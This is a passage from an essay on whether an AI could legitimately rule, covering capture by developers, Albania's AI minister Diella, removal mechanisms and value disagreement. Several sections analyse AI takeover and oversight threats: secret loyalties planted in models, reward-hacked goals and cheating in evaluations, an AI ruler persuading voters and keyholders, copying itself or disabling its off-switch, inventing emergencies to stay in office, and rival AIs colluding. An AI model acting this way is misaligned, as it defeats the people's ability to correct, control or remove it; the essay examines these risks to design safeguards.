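In *The China Model*, Bell argues that corruption is a graver threat to a political meritocracy than to a democracy because it does more to undermine public acceptance of the system. He reasons that voters can replace a corrupt government without losing faith in the system that let them choose it. Officials in a meritocracy have power because they are supposed to be more public-spirited than other people. If they turn out to be corrupt, the public has reason to doubt the whole system and cannot vote them out in a national election. The argument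 doesn't assume that elections prevent corruption, and many elected governments are more corrupt than Singapore's.

Bell recommends independent supervisors, higher salaries and moral education for officials. Higher pay would have no effect on an AI that has no use for money. An AI's moral education is its training, and the company that trains it is one of the parties that might want to corrupt it. That leaves supervision, which works only if the supervisors can tell what the AI is doing and act on what they find.

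### Who might capture an AI ruler

The greed of whoever controls an AI ruler can corrupt it, even though the AI has no family to enrich. A developer could train it to favour the developer's interests, for instance by taxing the company lightly. An operator, who runs the system from day to day, could bias its decisions without retraining it by choosing its instructions and data. For example, a finance ministry that wanted to underfund one region's schools could leave their repair bills out of the figures it gives the AI, and even an honest AI would then cut the schools' budget by mistake.

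Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for Forethought, describe how control of AI could turn into a seizure of power. They identify three dangers:

- **Open loyalty.** Leaders could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse illegal orders, with AI systems that obey the leaders personally.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone could build a hidden allegiance into AI systems, which would behave normally in tests and act for their real master later.
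- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves, for example in hacking, weapons design or strategy, while everyone who might oppose them has weaker ones.

Secret loyalty to a plotter is the danger that matters most with an AI ruler. The plotter would not need military force, because every order would come from the lawful government. AI systems also help build their successors, so they might pass the loyalty on. Someone who planted it in a minor system could control a government years later without ever appearing in public.

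Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to agree on rules against using AI for coups, let outside experts audit models for hidden loyalties, and give several parties access to the most powerful capabilities. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander instead sees AI soldiers loyal to democracy as the best guard against a coup. But whoever trained those soldiers would be well placed to make them loyal to someone else.

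Human officials can also resist a ruler's orders, a protection that automation removes. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on this resistance, which arises because officials have different views and incentives and contest each other's decisions. The framers of the US Constitution relied on such conflict when they separated powers. In a tax office with 5,000 employees, someone would probably leak an order to audit the president's critics. If one AI does all their work, whoever controls it controls the office. Resistance from officials also delays good policies, which is part of the reason people want to hand government to an AI.

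### Albania's AI minister

The nearest real case is in Albania. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister of state for artificial intelligence to Diella, a chatbot that already helped citizens use the government's online portal. According to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026), he promised that public tenders, in which firms compete for government contracts, would become completely free of corruption. Albania must reduce corruption to join the European Union, and Rama calls it a country of cousins, where everyone knows someone. In a speech on a screen in parliament, Diella's avatar was scripted to stress that it had no relatives to favour and no friends to reward with contracts.

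The title gave Diella very little power. Rama said at the start that the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella, only the fast processing of data. A year later, El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reported that Diella had no ministry, staff or budget of its own, and that nobody had named a person legally responsible for its decisions. Political responsibility stayed with Rama. According to Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht*, he called Diella his daughter and praised her loyalty to her father. He was presumably joking, but AKSHI, the state agency that developed and runs Diella, does report directly to him as prime minister.

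In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors put AKSHI's director and her deputy under house arrest. The prosecutors allege that people at the agency took bribes to rig tenders for a criminal group, which won contracts worth tens of millions of euros. The allegations also include kidnapping and intimidating a businessman to make him withdraw from a tender. The authorities have frozen more than €40 million in property, vehicles and cash. As of September 2026 there was no sign that anyone had used Diella itself to commit fraud.

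Even a perfectly honest AI might not have stopped the alleged scheme. If threats keep a rival from bidding, a system that compares bids will correctly pick the best of those it receives. Human prosecutors uncovered the case, in a unit that Albania set up in 2019. Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție* notes that EU officials credit this unit with good results against high-level corruption. The unit is the kind of independent supervisor that Bell recommends. Diella has probably helped in a smaller way, because citizens who apply for documents online no longer have to bribe a clerk to get them quickly.

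Thirty-nine opposition legislators asked Albania's Constitutional Court to annul the parts of two presidential decrees that concern Diella. They argued, among other things, that the decrees had created a new ministry without a basis in law. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026, leaving the decrees in force, Albanian Daily News reported in *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). The court's main reasons were that the decrees created no new powers for it to review and that the legislators lacked standing to bring a dispute between branches of government.

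In the court's full reasons, published on 9 November, the judges described Diella, despite its ministerial title, as a software platform that has no legal personality, cannot act independently and does not belong to the cabinet, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). Public bodies that use AI must keep it under human oversight and be able to suspend it if someone may have manipulated its data. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) adds that the official who has the legal power to act remains accountable for anything done through an AI system. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

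So Diella is at most an adviser, and it may not yet even advise on tenders. In September 2026 the head of Albania's procurement agency told investigative reporters that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished drafting the technical specifications. Albania therefore provides no evidence on whether an AI would award contracts more honestly than people do. It does show that an AI's lack of relatives is a poor guarantee against favoritism, since the people who run it may have many relatives of their own.

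### Goals that nobody chose

An AI can fail to serve the public even if nobody has tried to corrupt it. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that scores well, and it may end up with goals they did not intend. If they reward an AI only for reducing complaints about hospitals, it might learn to improve the hospitals or to make complaining difficult, and both would earn the same reward.

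The cheating METR found in its evaluations is one sign that developers cannot yet rule out such failures. A developer might test a new model, find that it does not reliably stay within its authority, and cancel the release.

The model could not be relied on to stay within its authority, which is close to the least that a constitution requires of an officeholder. The test results would not show that it was seeking power. It may only have been trying to finish the job, like a builder who knocks down a wall that the client wanted to keep. The developer could cancel the release because nobody depended on the model yet, but a country that found the same fault in its head of government would need some way to remove it from office.

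### Popper's question and Han Fei's mediocre kings

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that Plato had misled political philosophy by asking who should rule. Popper thought the question invited answers that are hard to object to, such as "the wise" or "the best", and distracted people from asking what limits a ruler should have. He believed that rulers had rarely been above average, either morally or intellectually, so it was reckless to base politics on the hope of getting excellent ones. He proposed asking instead how to organize institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He called a government a democracy if people can get rid of it without bloodshed, and a tyranny if they can do so only by a successful revolution.

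An irremovable AI is a tyrant by this test, however well it governs. Its defenders could reply that Popper's low opinion of rulers comes from human history, and that if an AI were reliably excellent, the power to remove it would only interrupt good government and sometimes end it by mistake.

But removal can be worth its cost even if bad rulers are rare. Suppose a good AI ruler produces benefits worth 100 a year, while a bad one does harm worth 1,000 a year. Keeping the AI removable costs a tenth of the benefits, but lets people dismiss a bad ruler after one year, after which they gain and lose nothing. If *p* is the probability that the ruler is bad, the expected totals over fifty years are:

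Irremovable: 5,000(1 − p) − 50,000p = 5,000 − 55,000p

Removable: 4,500(1 − p) − 1,000p = 4,500 − 5,500p

The removable ruler is the better choice whenever *p* is above about 1%. These numbers are invented, and a smaller harm or a more burdensome removal procedure would raise the threshold. But the probation in the last section left a risk of almost 10%, well above 1%.

Han Fei had made a similar case against relying on excellent rulers more than two thousand years earlier. He thought that rulers as good as the sage-kings, or as bad as the worst tyrants, appear about once in a thousand generations. Since nearly all rulers are mediocre, he argued, a state needs laws and offices that a mediocre ruler can operate. He compared telling people to wait for a sage to telling a starving man to wait for fine grain and meat. He also compared government to driving a chariot, arguing that average drivers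 could cover a thousand *li* in a day, as a legendary driver could, if the state stationed fresh horses every fifty *li*.

Han Fei's laws restrained ministers much more than kings, and he gave subjects no peaceful way to remove a king who was worse than mediocre. He therefore supports only part of Popper's position. His methods for controlling ministers also could not be applied directly to an AI. He told rulers to compare what ministers promised with what they delivered, and to keep control of reward and punishment, which he called the "two handles". A ruler could still hold an AI minister to its promises, but reward and punishment would not influence an AI that wanted nothing.

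### Whether elections could discipline an AI

Elections discipline human politicians partly by making them afraid of losing. An AI that doesn't care about staying in office isn't afraid of losing, and this indifference is also what made it hard to fit into Kim's account of responsibility. If an AI does care, it has a motive to manipulate voters. In either case, elections would protect people mainly by letting them remove a bad ruler, which voters can do only if they form their own opinion of it.

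Research on AI persuasion gives a reason to doubt that they could. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, arranged short online debates in which people faced either a human opponent or GPT-4, an AI model that OpenAI released in 2023. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, such as their age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than the human debaters. Systems released since then may well be more persuasive.

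A small persuasive effect could decide an election. If 55% of voters want to dismiss an AI president, and conversations with it win over one in ten of those voters, the share falls to 49.5% and the president stays in office. Changing votes may be harder than changing opinions in a short debate, though, because many voters have firm party loyalties and hear from both sides during a campaign. Opposing candidates could also use persuasive AI systems.

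The ruler would still have an advantage if it already dealt with every citizen about taxes, benefits and hospital appointments. It could put its case to each citizen privately, in terms chosen for that person, and journalists could not check millions of different conversations. A country could ban it from campaigning, or let it address the public only in published statements that are the same for everyone.

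Such rules conflict with Slater's requirement that an AI ruler give the public reasons for its policies, because explaining a policy well is a way of persuading people to support it. A very persuasive AI could give equally fluent reasons for a good law or a bad one and win informed consent to either. People who change their minds after talking to it may have learned something, but no one can tell from the vote count whether they did. Elections would therefore be most useful if voters had, and could understand, sources of information that the ruler did not control.

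### Opacity and the duty to explain

The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that government by algorithm threatens legitimacy because people cannot understand it. He calls such a system "algocracy", which means that algorithms organize the information behind public decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. The term covers systems that only advise officials as well as ones that act alone. His argument is:

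1. Legitimate decision procedures must allow people to take part in them and to comprehend them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts goods wherever there is free shelf space, so unrelated products sit side by side. The workers know that this saves space, but they can't find anything without directions from the system. Danaher fears that public decision-making could come to depend on algorithms in the same way, through a series of changes that each seem sensible.

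Danaher thinks people need to know more than what a system is for. If an algorithm selects someone for a tax audit, that person should be able to examine the factors behind the choice, not just be told that the system finds likely tax evaders. Human review would only partly help. Reviewers can't challenge an algorithm they don't understand, and if only specialists understand it, everyone else has to trust the specialists, which brings back rule by experts. But Danaher stops short of saying that people should dismantle such systems, because more accurate or less biased decisions may be worth some loss of understanding.

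Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity can make a government illegitimate, but only by leading it to breach duties it owes the public. For example, a minister who hides the reasons for closing a hospital may breach a duty to justify the closure to its patients. Volkov argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be bound by such duties in the relevant sense, so the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force. He concludes that critics of algocracy need better grounds for calling it illegitimate, not that it is legitimate.

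The philosopher Seth Lazar offers one possible ground. He holds that, with rare exceptions, the powerful can exercise power legitimately only if they can adequately explain their decisions to the people they act for. An AI that can't explain itself fails this condition, whether or not it can have duties.

Another answer is that the duties bind the people who use the algorithm. The Albanian court took this position when it held the competent official accountable for anything done through AI. This works well when the AI is an adviser or a delegate, since an official who can't explain its output can decline to act on it. It does not work for an AI ruler that no one can remove, because no human official would have the power to act differently.

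Volkov's point is also hard to use in defense of AI rule. Floods have no duties, so a flood that destroys a house violates nobody's rights, but nobody owes it obedience. If an AI is outside the moral relationships that give rulers their duties, it is hard to see how it could have a ruler's right to command. If a defender replies that the right belongs to the state and the AI merely fills an office, then the state would owe the public explanations for what the AI does in that office.

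### Term limits, rival systems and shutdown powers

Defenders of AI rule can propose ways to remove the ruler that require less of voters. These would be useful if the AI were only somewhat more able than the people it governs, but they would also need to work if the gap were very large. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a reasonable chance that within a year AI systems will be so much better than humans at almost everything that people would have very little chance of controlling them. This is one researcher's judgment, and others expect much slower progress.

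A term limit removes an AI ruler on a fixed date, whatever its record, so nobody needs to assess how well it has governed. The limit also has to cover new versions of the same model and systems that the outgoing ruler helped to design, since any fault or hidden loyalty may continue in them. There also has to be someone able to take over. After ten years of AI government, few people might know how to set a budget or manage an epidemic. A country could preserve these skills by having a human cabinet govern for one month every year, though government would be worse during that month.

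If an AI ruler is far more capable than the people it governs, a term limit depends on the AI's willingness to leave. An aligned AI would leave when its term ended, but it is the ruler people have least reason to remove. A misaligned AI might find a lawful excuse to stay, such as an emergency that only it could handle, and people might be unable to tell whether the emergency was real.

Rival AI systems are more promising, because one could match the ruler's ability even if no human could. The last section considered such systems as inspectors. To remove the ruler, a rival would also need the power to force it out, and a system with that power could probably take the ruler's place. People would have to trust at least one of the two. It might also be easier for the systems to divide power than to fight over it, much as competing firms sometimes agree to fix prices.

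Alexander's "parliament of angels," described on Astral Codex Ten, spreads power much further. Each citizen trains an AI on their own political views, and it negotiates with everyone else's AIs and votes as the citizen would if better informed. There is no single ruler to remove, and citizens can override their own representative at any time by voting directly, without needing a majority. But if one company supplied most of the representatives, a hidden loyalty in its model could control the parliament. Citizens who could not follow the negotiations would also rarely know when to step in.

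The most direct way to remove an AI ruler is a switch that turns it off. Whoever controls the switch can use it to blackmail the government. Dividing control among several people reduces this danger but makes it harder to shut down a bad ruler. Suppose seven people hold keys. Each has a 10% chance of being corrupt enough to help shut down a good ruler, and a 10% chance of failing to act against a bad one. The table shows how often the switch would fail if the keyholders decide independently. In the last column, a bad ruler has talked to the keyholders and raised each one's chance of failing to act to 60%.

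| Keys needed | A good ruler is shut down | A bad ruler stays on | A persuasive bad ruler stays on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 52% | Almost never | 3% |
| Four | 0.3% | 0.3% | 71% |
| Seven | Almost never | 52% | 99.8% |

Requiring four keys to turn off the ruler works very well until the ruler can influence the keyholders. It then fails more often than a single keyholder, who would fail 60% of the time. The jury theorem works in reverse here, as it does when disinformation misleads an electorate. Requiring one key protects best against persuasion, but it lets anyone who corrupts a single keyholder turn off a good government. The keyholders could refuse all contact with the ruler, but they would then need another source of information about its behavior.

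These figures also depend on the switch working. A sufficiently capable AI could copy itself elsewhere or disable the switch in advance, so the keyholders might have only one chance to act, and might not know when it had passed. The AI might not need to do either if it ran the hospitals, the electricity grid and the payment system, because turning it off could then kill thousands of people, and the keyholders might reasonably leave it on. They would have a real choice only if the country had kept a slower system that people could run without the AI, and had practised switching to it.

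## Whether political questions have correct answers when values differ

People can remove a bad AI ruler only if enough of them agree that it is bad. Suppose two people share the power to shut down an AI ruler. One wants to shut it down because poor families have gained nothing under its government, and the other wants to keep it because most people are richer. They could disagree about this even if they accept all the same statistics. The case for rule by the most competent assumes that such disputes have correct answers, which Estlund calls the truth tenet.

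### Facts, interests and ways of life

Political disagreements can be about facts, about whose interests count and how much, or about how to live. In *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano (2012) similarly lists the subjects of democratic discussion as people's interests, how to accommodate them justly, how to advance them, and the consequences.

Factual questions, such as whether a vaccine is safe or how many jobs a tax would destroy, have correct answers. An AI that knew more than anyone else could settle disagreements about them, at least among people who trusted it.

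When people disagree about whose interests count, knowing the facts does less to resolve the disagreement. An AI could predict which towns will flood in eighty years and what protecting them would cost, but the forecast would not show how much today's taxpayers should give up for people not yet born.

People might disagree about how to live when they decide whether shops should close on Sundays, or whether a fishing town should keep its boats or switch to better-paid factory work. An AI could tell the town how many people in similar places regretted the change. It could also correct people's mistakes about what their own values require. Ivanković (2015), in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, mentions a Muslim patient who refuses an intravenous drip because he wrongly believes it would break his fast. Someone who knew the doctrine better could correct him, but the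 correction would not settle how much his faith should matter to him.

### What a perfect forecast leaves open

Suppose an AI with perfect forecasts compares two economic policies. Policy X raises average income by 10% and the income of the poorest fifth by nothing. Policy Y raises average income by 4% and the income of the poorest fifth by 8%. To rank them, a government has to decide how much the poorest fifth's gain matters. If *w* is the weight on that gain, from 0 to 1, and 1 − *w* is the weight on the average gain, the policies score:

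X: 10(1 − w) + 0w = 10 − 10w

Y: 4(1 − w) + 8w = 4 + 4w

Y is better when 4 + 4*w* is greater than 10 − 10*w*, or when *w* is above 3/7 (about 0.43). Someone with a weight of 0.3 prefers X, by 7.0 to 5.2. Someone with a weight of 0.6 prefers Y, by 6.4 to 4.0. The two agree on the forecasts, so better forecasts could not settle which weight to use.

Knowledge can still change what people choose. If the AI found that Y would raise the poorest fifth's income by only 5%, the threshold would rise to 0.55, and someone with a weight of 0.5 would switch from Y to X.

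The AI might also discover a policy that nobody had thought of. Suppose policy Z raises average income by 9% and the poorest fifth's by 7%. Its score is 9 − 2w, so everyone with a weight between about 0.13 and 0.83 prefers it to both X and Y. The two people who disagreed would now choose the same policy without changing their values. Finding such policies might be the most valuable thing a highly capable AI could do about political conflict. But it would eventually run out of them, and somebody would have to lose in each choice that remained.

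The choice of measure is also a value judgement. Suppose average income is $30,000 and the poorest fifth's is $10,000. X then adds $3,000 to the average, while Y adds $1,200 to the average and $800 to the incomes of the poorest fifth. If the government measures gains in dollars instead of percentages, Y is better only when *w* is above about 0.69, so the person with a weight of 0.6 would now choose X. Neither measure includes ways of life, so if X worked by closing family farms, its score would not include the loss of the farmers' way of life.

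### Whether an AI could know the right weight

One reply is that the AI could know how much weight each value should get, as well as what a policy would do. Moral realism holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If moral realism is correct, an AI that reasoned about morality better than people do might discover such truths, as Adelstein hopes.

Some weights seem mistaken. A government that ignored the poorest fifth because they belonged to a despised minority would be wrong even if most citizens approved. An AI might also find less obvious errors. For example, a voter might care a great deal about the poor in school policy but hardly at all in hospital policy, and be unable to explain the difference. Such cases make the truth tenet hard to reject outright.

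But AI rule needs answers precise enough to choose between policies. Morality might rule out weights below 0.2 and above 0.8 without favouring any weight in between, in which case X and Y would both be permissible. Bhatia (2018), in *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy*, quotes Raz's view that many of our decisions are "under-determined by reason", so that what we happen to care about can settle them. If the fishing town's choice is like this, an AI has no right answer to find until the townspeople decide.

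Even if there were one correct weight, it would be hard to check whether an AI had found it. People can compare a forecast with what happens, but no event will show that *w* should have been 0.5. Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, describes two objections to giving experts special power: that there are no experts on ethical questions, and that there is no adequate way to assess moral expertise. An excellent forecasting record would not answer either objection. Bhatia quotes the political theorist Alfred Moore's remark that a general "knows how to go to war but not whether to go to war".

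A moral realist can reply that people sometimes recognize a better moral argument when they hear it. If an AI's arguments persuaded people who started from very different positions, that would be some evidence that it understood morality better than they did. The evidence would be stronger if the AI could not have persuaded them of the opposite just as easily.

Confucians also face this problem. In *Merit, democracy, and the Confucian imagination* (2025), the political philosopher Elena Ziliotti suggests reconstructing a Confucian idea of political truth that partly resembles the pragmatist one, which emphasizes people's satisfaction with practical situations. She also thinks justifying politics by a single moral absolute, the Way, is problematic today. If the truth about a policy depends partly on whether people find they can live well under it, even a sage could not fully know it in advance.

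### Letting citizens choose the goals

Another reply is to leave values to citizens. Christiano proposes a division of labour in which citizens choose society's aims while legislators and experts work out the means. As Brennan explains in *Values Only Voting* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2017), the reason is that citizens would have to become experts in sociology, economics and political science to know the best means. In Sætra's technocracy, society's fundamental goals stay under democratic control and an AI takes the experts' role.

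In Christiano's scheme, citizens choose the missing weight. Ivanković explains that the aims they choose include both the values themselves and "the trade-offs between those values". In practice, citizens mostly choose between packages of aims that parties and civil society groups have prepared. One party might propose a weight of 0.3 and another 0.6, and the AI would then find the policy that scored best using the winning party's weight.

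Christiano still lets experts influence the choice of aims by filtering out those that conflict with scientific findings. He relies on chains of overlapping understanding to connect experts and citizens. An economist explains a theory to a policy analyst, who explains what they can to a politician or journalist, who explains it to the public. Citizens can then see to some extent whether policies are achieving the aims they chose. If no human expert could follow an AI's reasoning, this chain would fail at the first step unless the AI could explain itself well enough to take the economist's place.

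Citizens' answers may also depend on the question's wording. Ivanković discusses framing effects, in which people decide differently when the same problem is worded differently. Voters might choose X if they read that Y gives up six points of growth in average income, and Y if they read that X leaves the poorest with nothing. Whoever words the question therefore has some power over how citizens weigh these outcomes, so an AI should not word it alone.

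Some goals have no definite meaning until people choose the means. Suppose 90% of a city's voters want every child to have a fair chance of a place at a good school. The most popular school has 100 places and 300 applicants. It could allocate the places in several ways, each fair in one sense and unfair in another. A lottery would give every child a one-in-three chance. Taking the children who live nearest would keep neighbours together but favour families who can afford to live near the school. An exam would reward effort but also private tutoring.

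An AI that chose the lottery would be deciding what the voters meant by a fair chance, as well as finding the best means to their goal. Many of them might not have meant anything so specific. They may discover what they think only when their own child loses the lottery and has to cross the city every morning. If the AI instead asked them to choose between the three methods, the voters would be choosing the means themselves.

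De Vries, in *Means-Based and Ends-Based Epistocracy*, accepts that leaving the means to experts may override majority opinion. If compulsory vaccination and carbon taxes are the best ways to achieve goals the public has chosen, the state may impose them even if a majority objects. De Vries defines the best means as the most efficient morally acceptable ones. But people who oppose compulsory vaccination often agree that it would prevent disease and object that it is morally unacceptable. An expert on disease has no special knowledge of whether they are right about that.

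The philosopher Sor-hoon Tan borrows a distinction from Ronald Dworkin between "choice-sensitive" questions, whose right answers depend on what people prefer, and "choice-insensitive" ones, whose right answers don't. Tan would give the choice-insensitive questions to officials selected for merit. In *An epistemic case for confucian democracy*, Ziliotti (2020) doubts that anyone can sort political questions this way. She argues that most important questions are mixed. For instance, whether a country must deal with climate change may not depend on anyone's preferences, but how much it should spend partly does.

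The division of labour works better if citizens can revise their goals after they see what the means involve. The city could try the lottery for two years and then vote on whether to keep it. So the scheme suits an AI that has to keep asking the public to decide, but it doesn't justify giving an AI a list of goals and letting it govern from then on.

### Inferring values from what people say and do

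An AI might not need to ask people to vote on goals if it could learn their values from surveys, conversations and behaviour. Revel and Pénigaud's *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025) reports that one group of researchers modelled people's behaviour with 85% accuracy by giving a language model the transcript of a long interview with each person. Revel and Pénigaud think such tools could help a society understand itself, but that the results should not be binding.

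One of their reasons is that a single collective will may not exist. They describe seven voters who rank three candidates. Four voters rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, B, A. A wins if only first choices count. But if each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second, B beats A by 9 points to 8. Both rules are reasonable, and knowing every voter's ranking is not enough to decide which to use.

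The same problem arises with X and Y. Suppose an AI correctly infers that five citizens have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9. Three prefer X, so X would win a vote, but the average weight is 0.5, which favours Y. To choose between counting votes and averaging weights, the AI has to decide how much each person's view should count. It could ask citizens which rule they prefer, but it would then need a rule for combining their answers.

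People's preferences also depend on the circumstances in which they express them. Revel and Pénigaud compare secret ballots, which protect voters from pressure, with public ones, which make voters answerable for their choices. A person might support a tax rise in front of their neighbours but oppose it in private. Neither answer is obviously their real preference, so an AI that recorded both would still have to decide which to follow.

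### Why many people might know more than one ruler

Superior knowledge does not settle every question, and some democrats also deny that a small group of able rulers would have such knowledge. They give an epistemic defence of democracy, arguing that it is a way of reaching better decisions.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore bases her defence on cognitive diversity, or differences in how people approach problems. She relies on the "diversity trumps ability" theorem. Roughly, it shows that under certain conditions a varied group can solve a problem better than a group of the best individual problem-solvers, because the best ones tend to think alike and get stuck in the same place. According to Bhatia, Landemore thinks the simplest way to make a group more diverse is to include more people. Her argument differs from the jury theorem, in which large groups do well because independent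 errors cancel out.

The theorem assumes that the members of the group agree on what would count as a better solution. It is therefore useful for finding policy Z, which someone with an unusual background might think of first, but much less useful for choosing between X and Y, because people who weigh values differently disagree about which is better. Brennan also objects that an argument about ideal groups shows little about how well real democracies decide. An AI might be able to use more methods than any human group, although thousands of copies of one model could all get stuck on the same solution.

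In *Meritocratic democracy* (2024), Ziliotti claims that democratic rule is epistemically superior to meritocratic government. She argues that even the most able and virtuous rulers need information that is scattered across society. Her 2020 article gives the example of a plan for integrating immigrants, which will probably fail if its designers ignore the existing population's hopes and fears. Economists cannot work these out from growth figures.

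A meritocrat can reply that wise rulers would consult the public. Ziliotti therefore separates political participation, such as speaking at a hearing, from democratic participation, in which citizens share the power to decide. She cites research that found public consultations in China are often impressive, but that the Communist Party controls which subjects people may discuss. Elections give rulers a stronger reason to listen and give voters a chance to correct decisions that turned out badly.

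Bhatia makes a more modest claim about what citizens know. People are often too optimistic about risks and care too little about their own future, so he rejects the view of many democrats that each person is the best judge of their own interests. Under his "necessary interlocutor" principle, other people may judge someone's interests better than that person does, but only if they include the person in the discussion. A minister may know much more than a benefit claimant about poverty and still not know that officials at the local benefits office demand bribes.

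Rulers may also avoid learning such things. Bhatia cites an experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang in which one player divided money with another. In earlier versions, people tended to accept a slightly smaller payment if it gave the other player much more. When the experimenters hid the effect on the other player, more people took the larger payment, and most of those who acted selfishly did not press a free button that would have revealed the effect. Bhatia thinks privileged people have a similar reason to avoid information about injustices that benefit them, since it would threaten their view of themselves as good people.

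An AI without such a self-image would have no reason to avoid unwelcome evidence, and it could read every complaint that citizens sent. Ziliotti considers the arguments from diversity and avoidance her strongest epistemic ones against Confucian meritocrats, but both may be weaker against an AI. An AI would still need local information, though. It cannot read a complaint that nobody has written down, and people may not report a corrupt official to a system that the official's department runs.

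### If an AI could predict what everyone would say

Suppose an AI could predict, without asking, what each citizen would say about any policy, including after a long debate, and always chose what the majority would have chosen. It would know more about public opinion than elected politicians do. *Democracy without Shortcuts* (Lafont 2020) cites evidence that officials are often badly wrong about what their constituents want.

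Lafont also refers to Kolodny's distinction between correspondence, in which policy matches what people want, and contributory influence, in which people help to determine policy. The AI would achieve perfect correspondence. Citizens' opinions would still affect policy through the AI's predictions, but citizens could not decide when or how to use that influence. They could not, for example, withhold a vote in protest or bargain with it.

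If the predictions were perfect, rulers would not need to consult citizens for information, but consulting them might still help win their support. Bhatia points out that a plan may fail because the people it affects do not support it. He imagines a patient who feels ignored by his doctor and deliberately disregards the treatment. The patient would feel ignored even if the doctor had predicted everything he would have said. Citizens might likewise resist a policy that they would have accepted after a real debate.

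Some votes would also be necessary to check the AI's predictions. A country could use the predictions to make most decisions and hold real votes on a few chosen at random. If the AI predicted 60% support for a measure and only 45% voted for it, people would know that something was wrong. This check would work only if the AI could not identify beforehand which predictions people would check.

### When one set of values applies everywhere

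Human meritocracies also have to decide how to weigh competing values. An economics examination might show that a member of Bai's upper house can forecast the effects of X and Y, but not which one the member should choose. The Mohists wanted officials to promote wealth, population and good order, and had to decide what to do when these goals conflicted. Officials who have passed the same examinations may also come to share the same values. Recruiting more of them from poor families might not prevent this, because according to research that Ziliotti cites, people who rise to a higher class tend to adopt new political views along with a new way of life. So anyone who thinks this objection defeats AI rule should think it also defeats rule by a human elite.

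But human officials usually disagree to some extent. Suppose 100 provinces each choose between X and Y, and the weights of the officials who decide are spread evenly between 0.33 and 0.53. About half the provinces will choose each policy. If one AI decides for all of them, every province gets X if the AI's weight is 0.42 and Y if it is 0.44, and nobody knows how to check that number.

Uniform values have the advantage that the AI would treat similar people alike. Under the human officials, whether a poor family's income rises depends on which province it lives in, which is also arbitrary. However, a country where half the provinces have tried Y can compare the results, and people who dislike X can move. If every province has X, citizens have less evidence of what they are missing, and they may have nowhere to find it if neighbouring countries use the same AI. Their children would also grow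 up under policies based on that one weight, so after a generation the public might agree with the AI because of how it had governed them. That agreement would be poor evidence that the AI had been right.

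## Limited governing roles for AI, and what the public accepts

A country that did not want one AI's values applied everywhere could give AI a role in government without giving it the final say. An AI could advise officials who must respond to its advice publicly. It could act as a second chamber that can delay laws but not stop them. Or every citizen could have an AI representative that negotiates and votes for them, as in Alexander's "parliament of angels".

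| Design | Who makes the binding decision | Who can override the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI adviser | The responsible official | The official, who must publish reasons |
| AI chamber | The elected house, after any delay the AI imposes | The elected house, once the delay ends |
| Personal AI representatives | A majority of all votes, most of them cast by AIs | Each citizen, but only for their own vote |

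### An adviser that officials must answer

Suppose an AI recommends closing two of a region's seven hospitals. The health minister has thirty days to accept or reject the recommendation and publish reasons. Since the minister decides, nobody has to claim that the AI's competence gives it a right to rule. Voters can remove the minister, and the minister can stop using the AI. The objections about authority, equal standing and removal therefore have little force here, as long as the minister actually makes the decision.

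Capture is still a danger, because a company that biased the advice could influence policy without holding any office. The advice may also contain value judgements. A recommendation to close two hospitals, for example, depends on the judgement that better-equipped wards justify longer ambulance journeys. The AI could instead set out several options with their likely effects and leave the minister to rank them. Publishing the advice also helps, because journalists and opposition parties can look for mistakes in the AI's reasoning and the minister's.

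The rule should require reasons for accepting advice as well as for rejecting it. If only rejections need written reasons, a busy minister will find it easier to accept the advice.

### A chamber that can only delay

The second design borrows from hybrid regimes such as Bai's, in which a chamber selected for competence checks an elected one. An AI chamber could send back any bill with reasons, and the elected house could pass the bill unchanged a year later by a simple majority. Britain's House of Lords has a similar power over most bills.

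Unlike the adviser, this AI makes binding decisions, because the elected majority cannot bring the law into effect for a year. Its defenders must therefore explain where its power comes from. They need not rely on the authority tenet if citizens approved the arrangement and a later majority can abolish it. The complaint about equal standing is also weaker than it would be against a permanent veto.

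But a year's delay can amount to a permanent veto. If elections take place every four years, the AI can delay any bill from the final year until after the next election, when a new majority may drop it. In an epidemic, a law that arrives a year late may be useless. The constitution could exempt emergencies, but ministers would then have a reason to declare them. Ministers would also rewrite bills in advance to avoid a delay, so the AI would influence many laws that it never sent back.

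The chamber should have no power over laws on AI, because a company that built it could gain a great deal from a year's delay to new rules. Its members would also need to differ substantially from one another, since a hundred copies of one model might amount to a single opinion. Like Brennan's epistocratic council, the chamber could not force a legislature to act.

### A representative for every citizen

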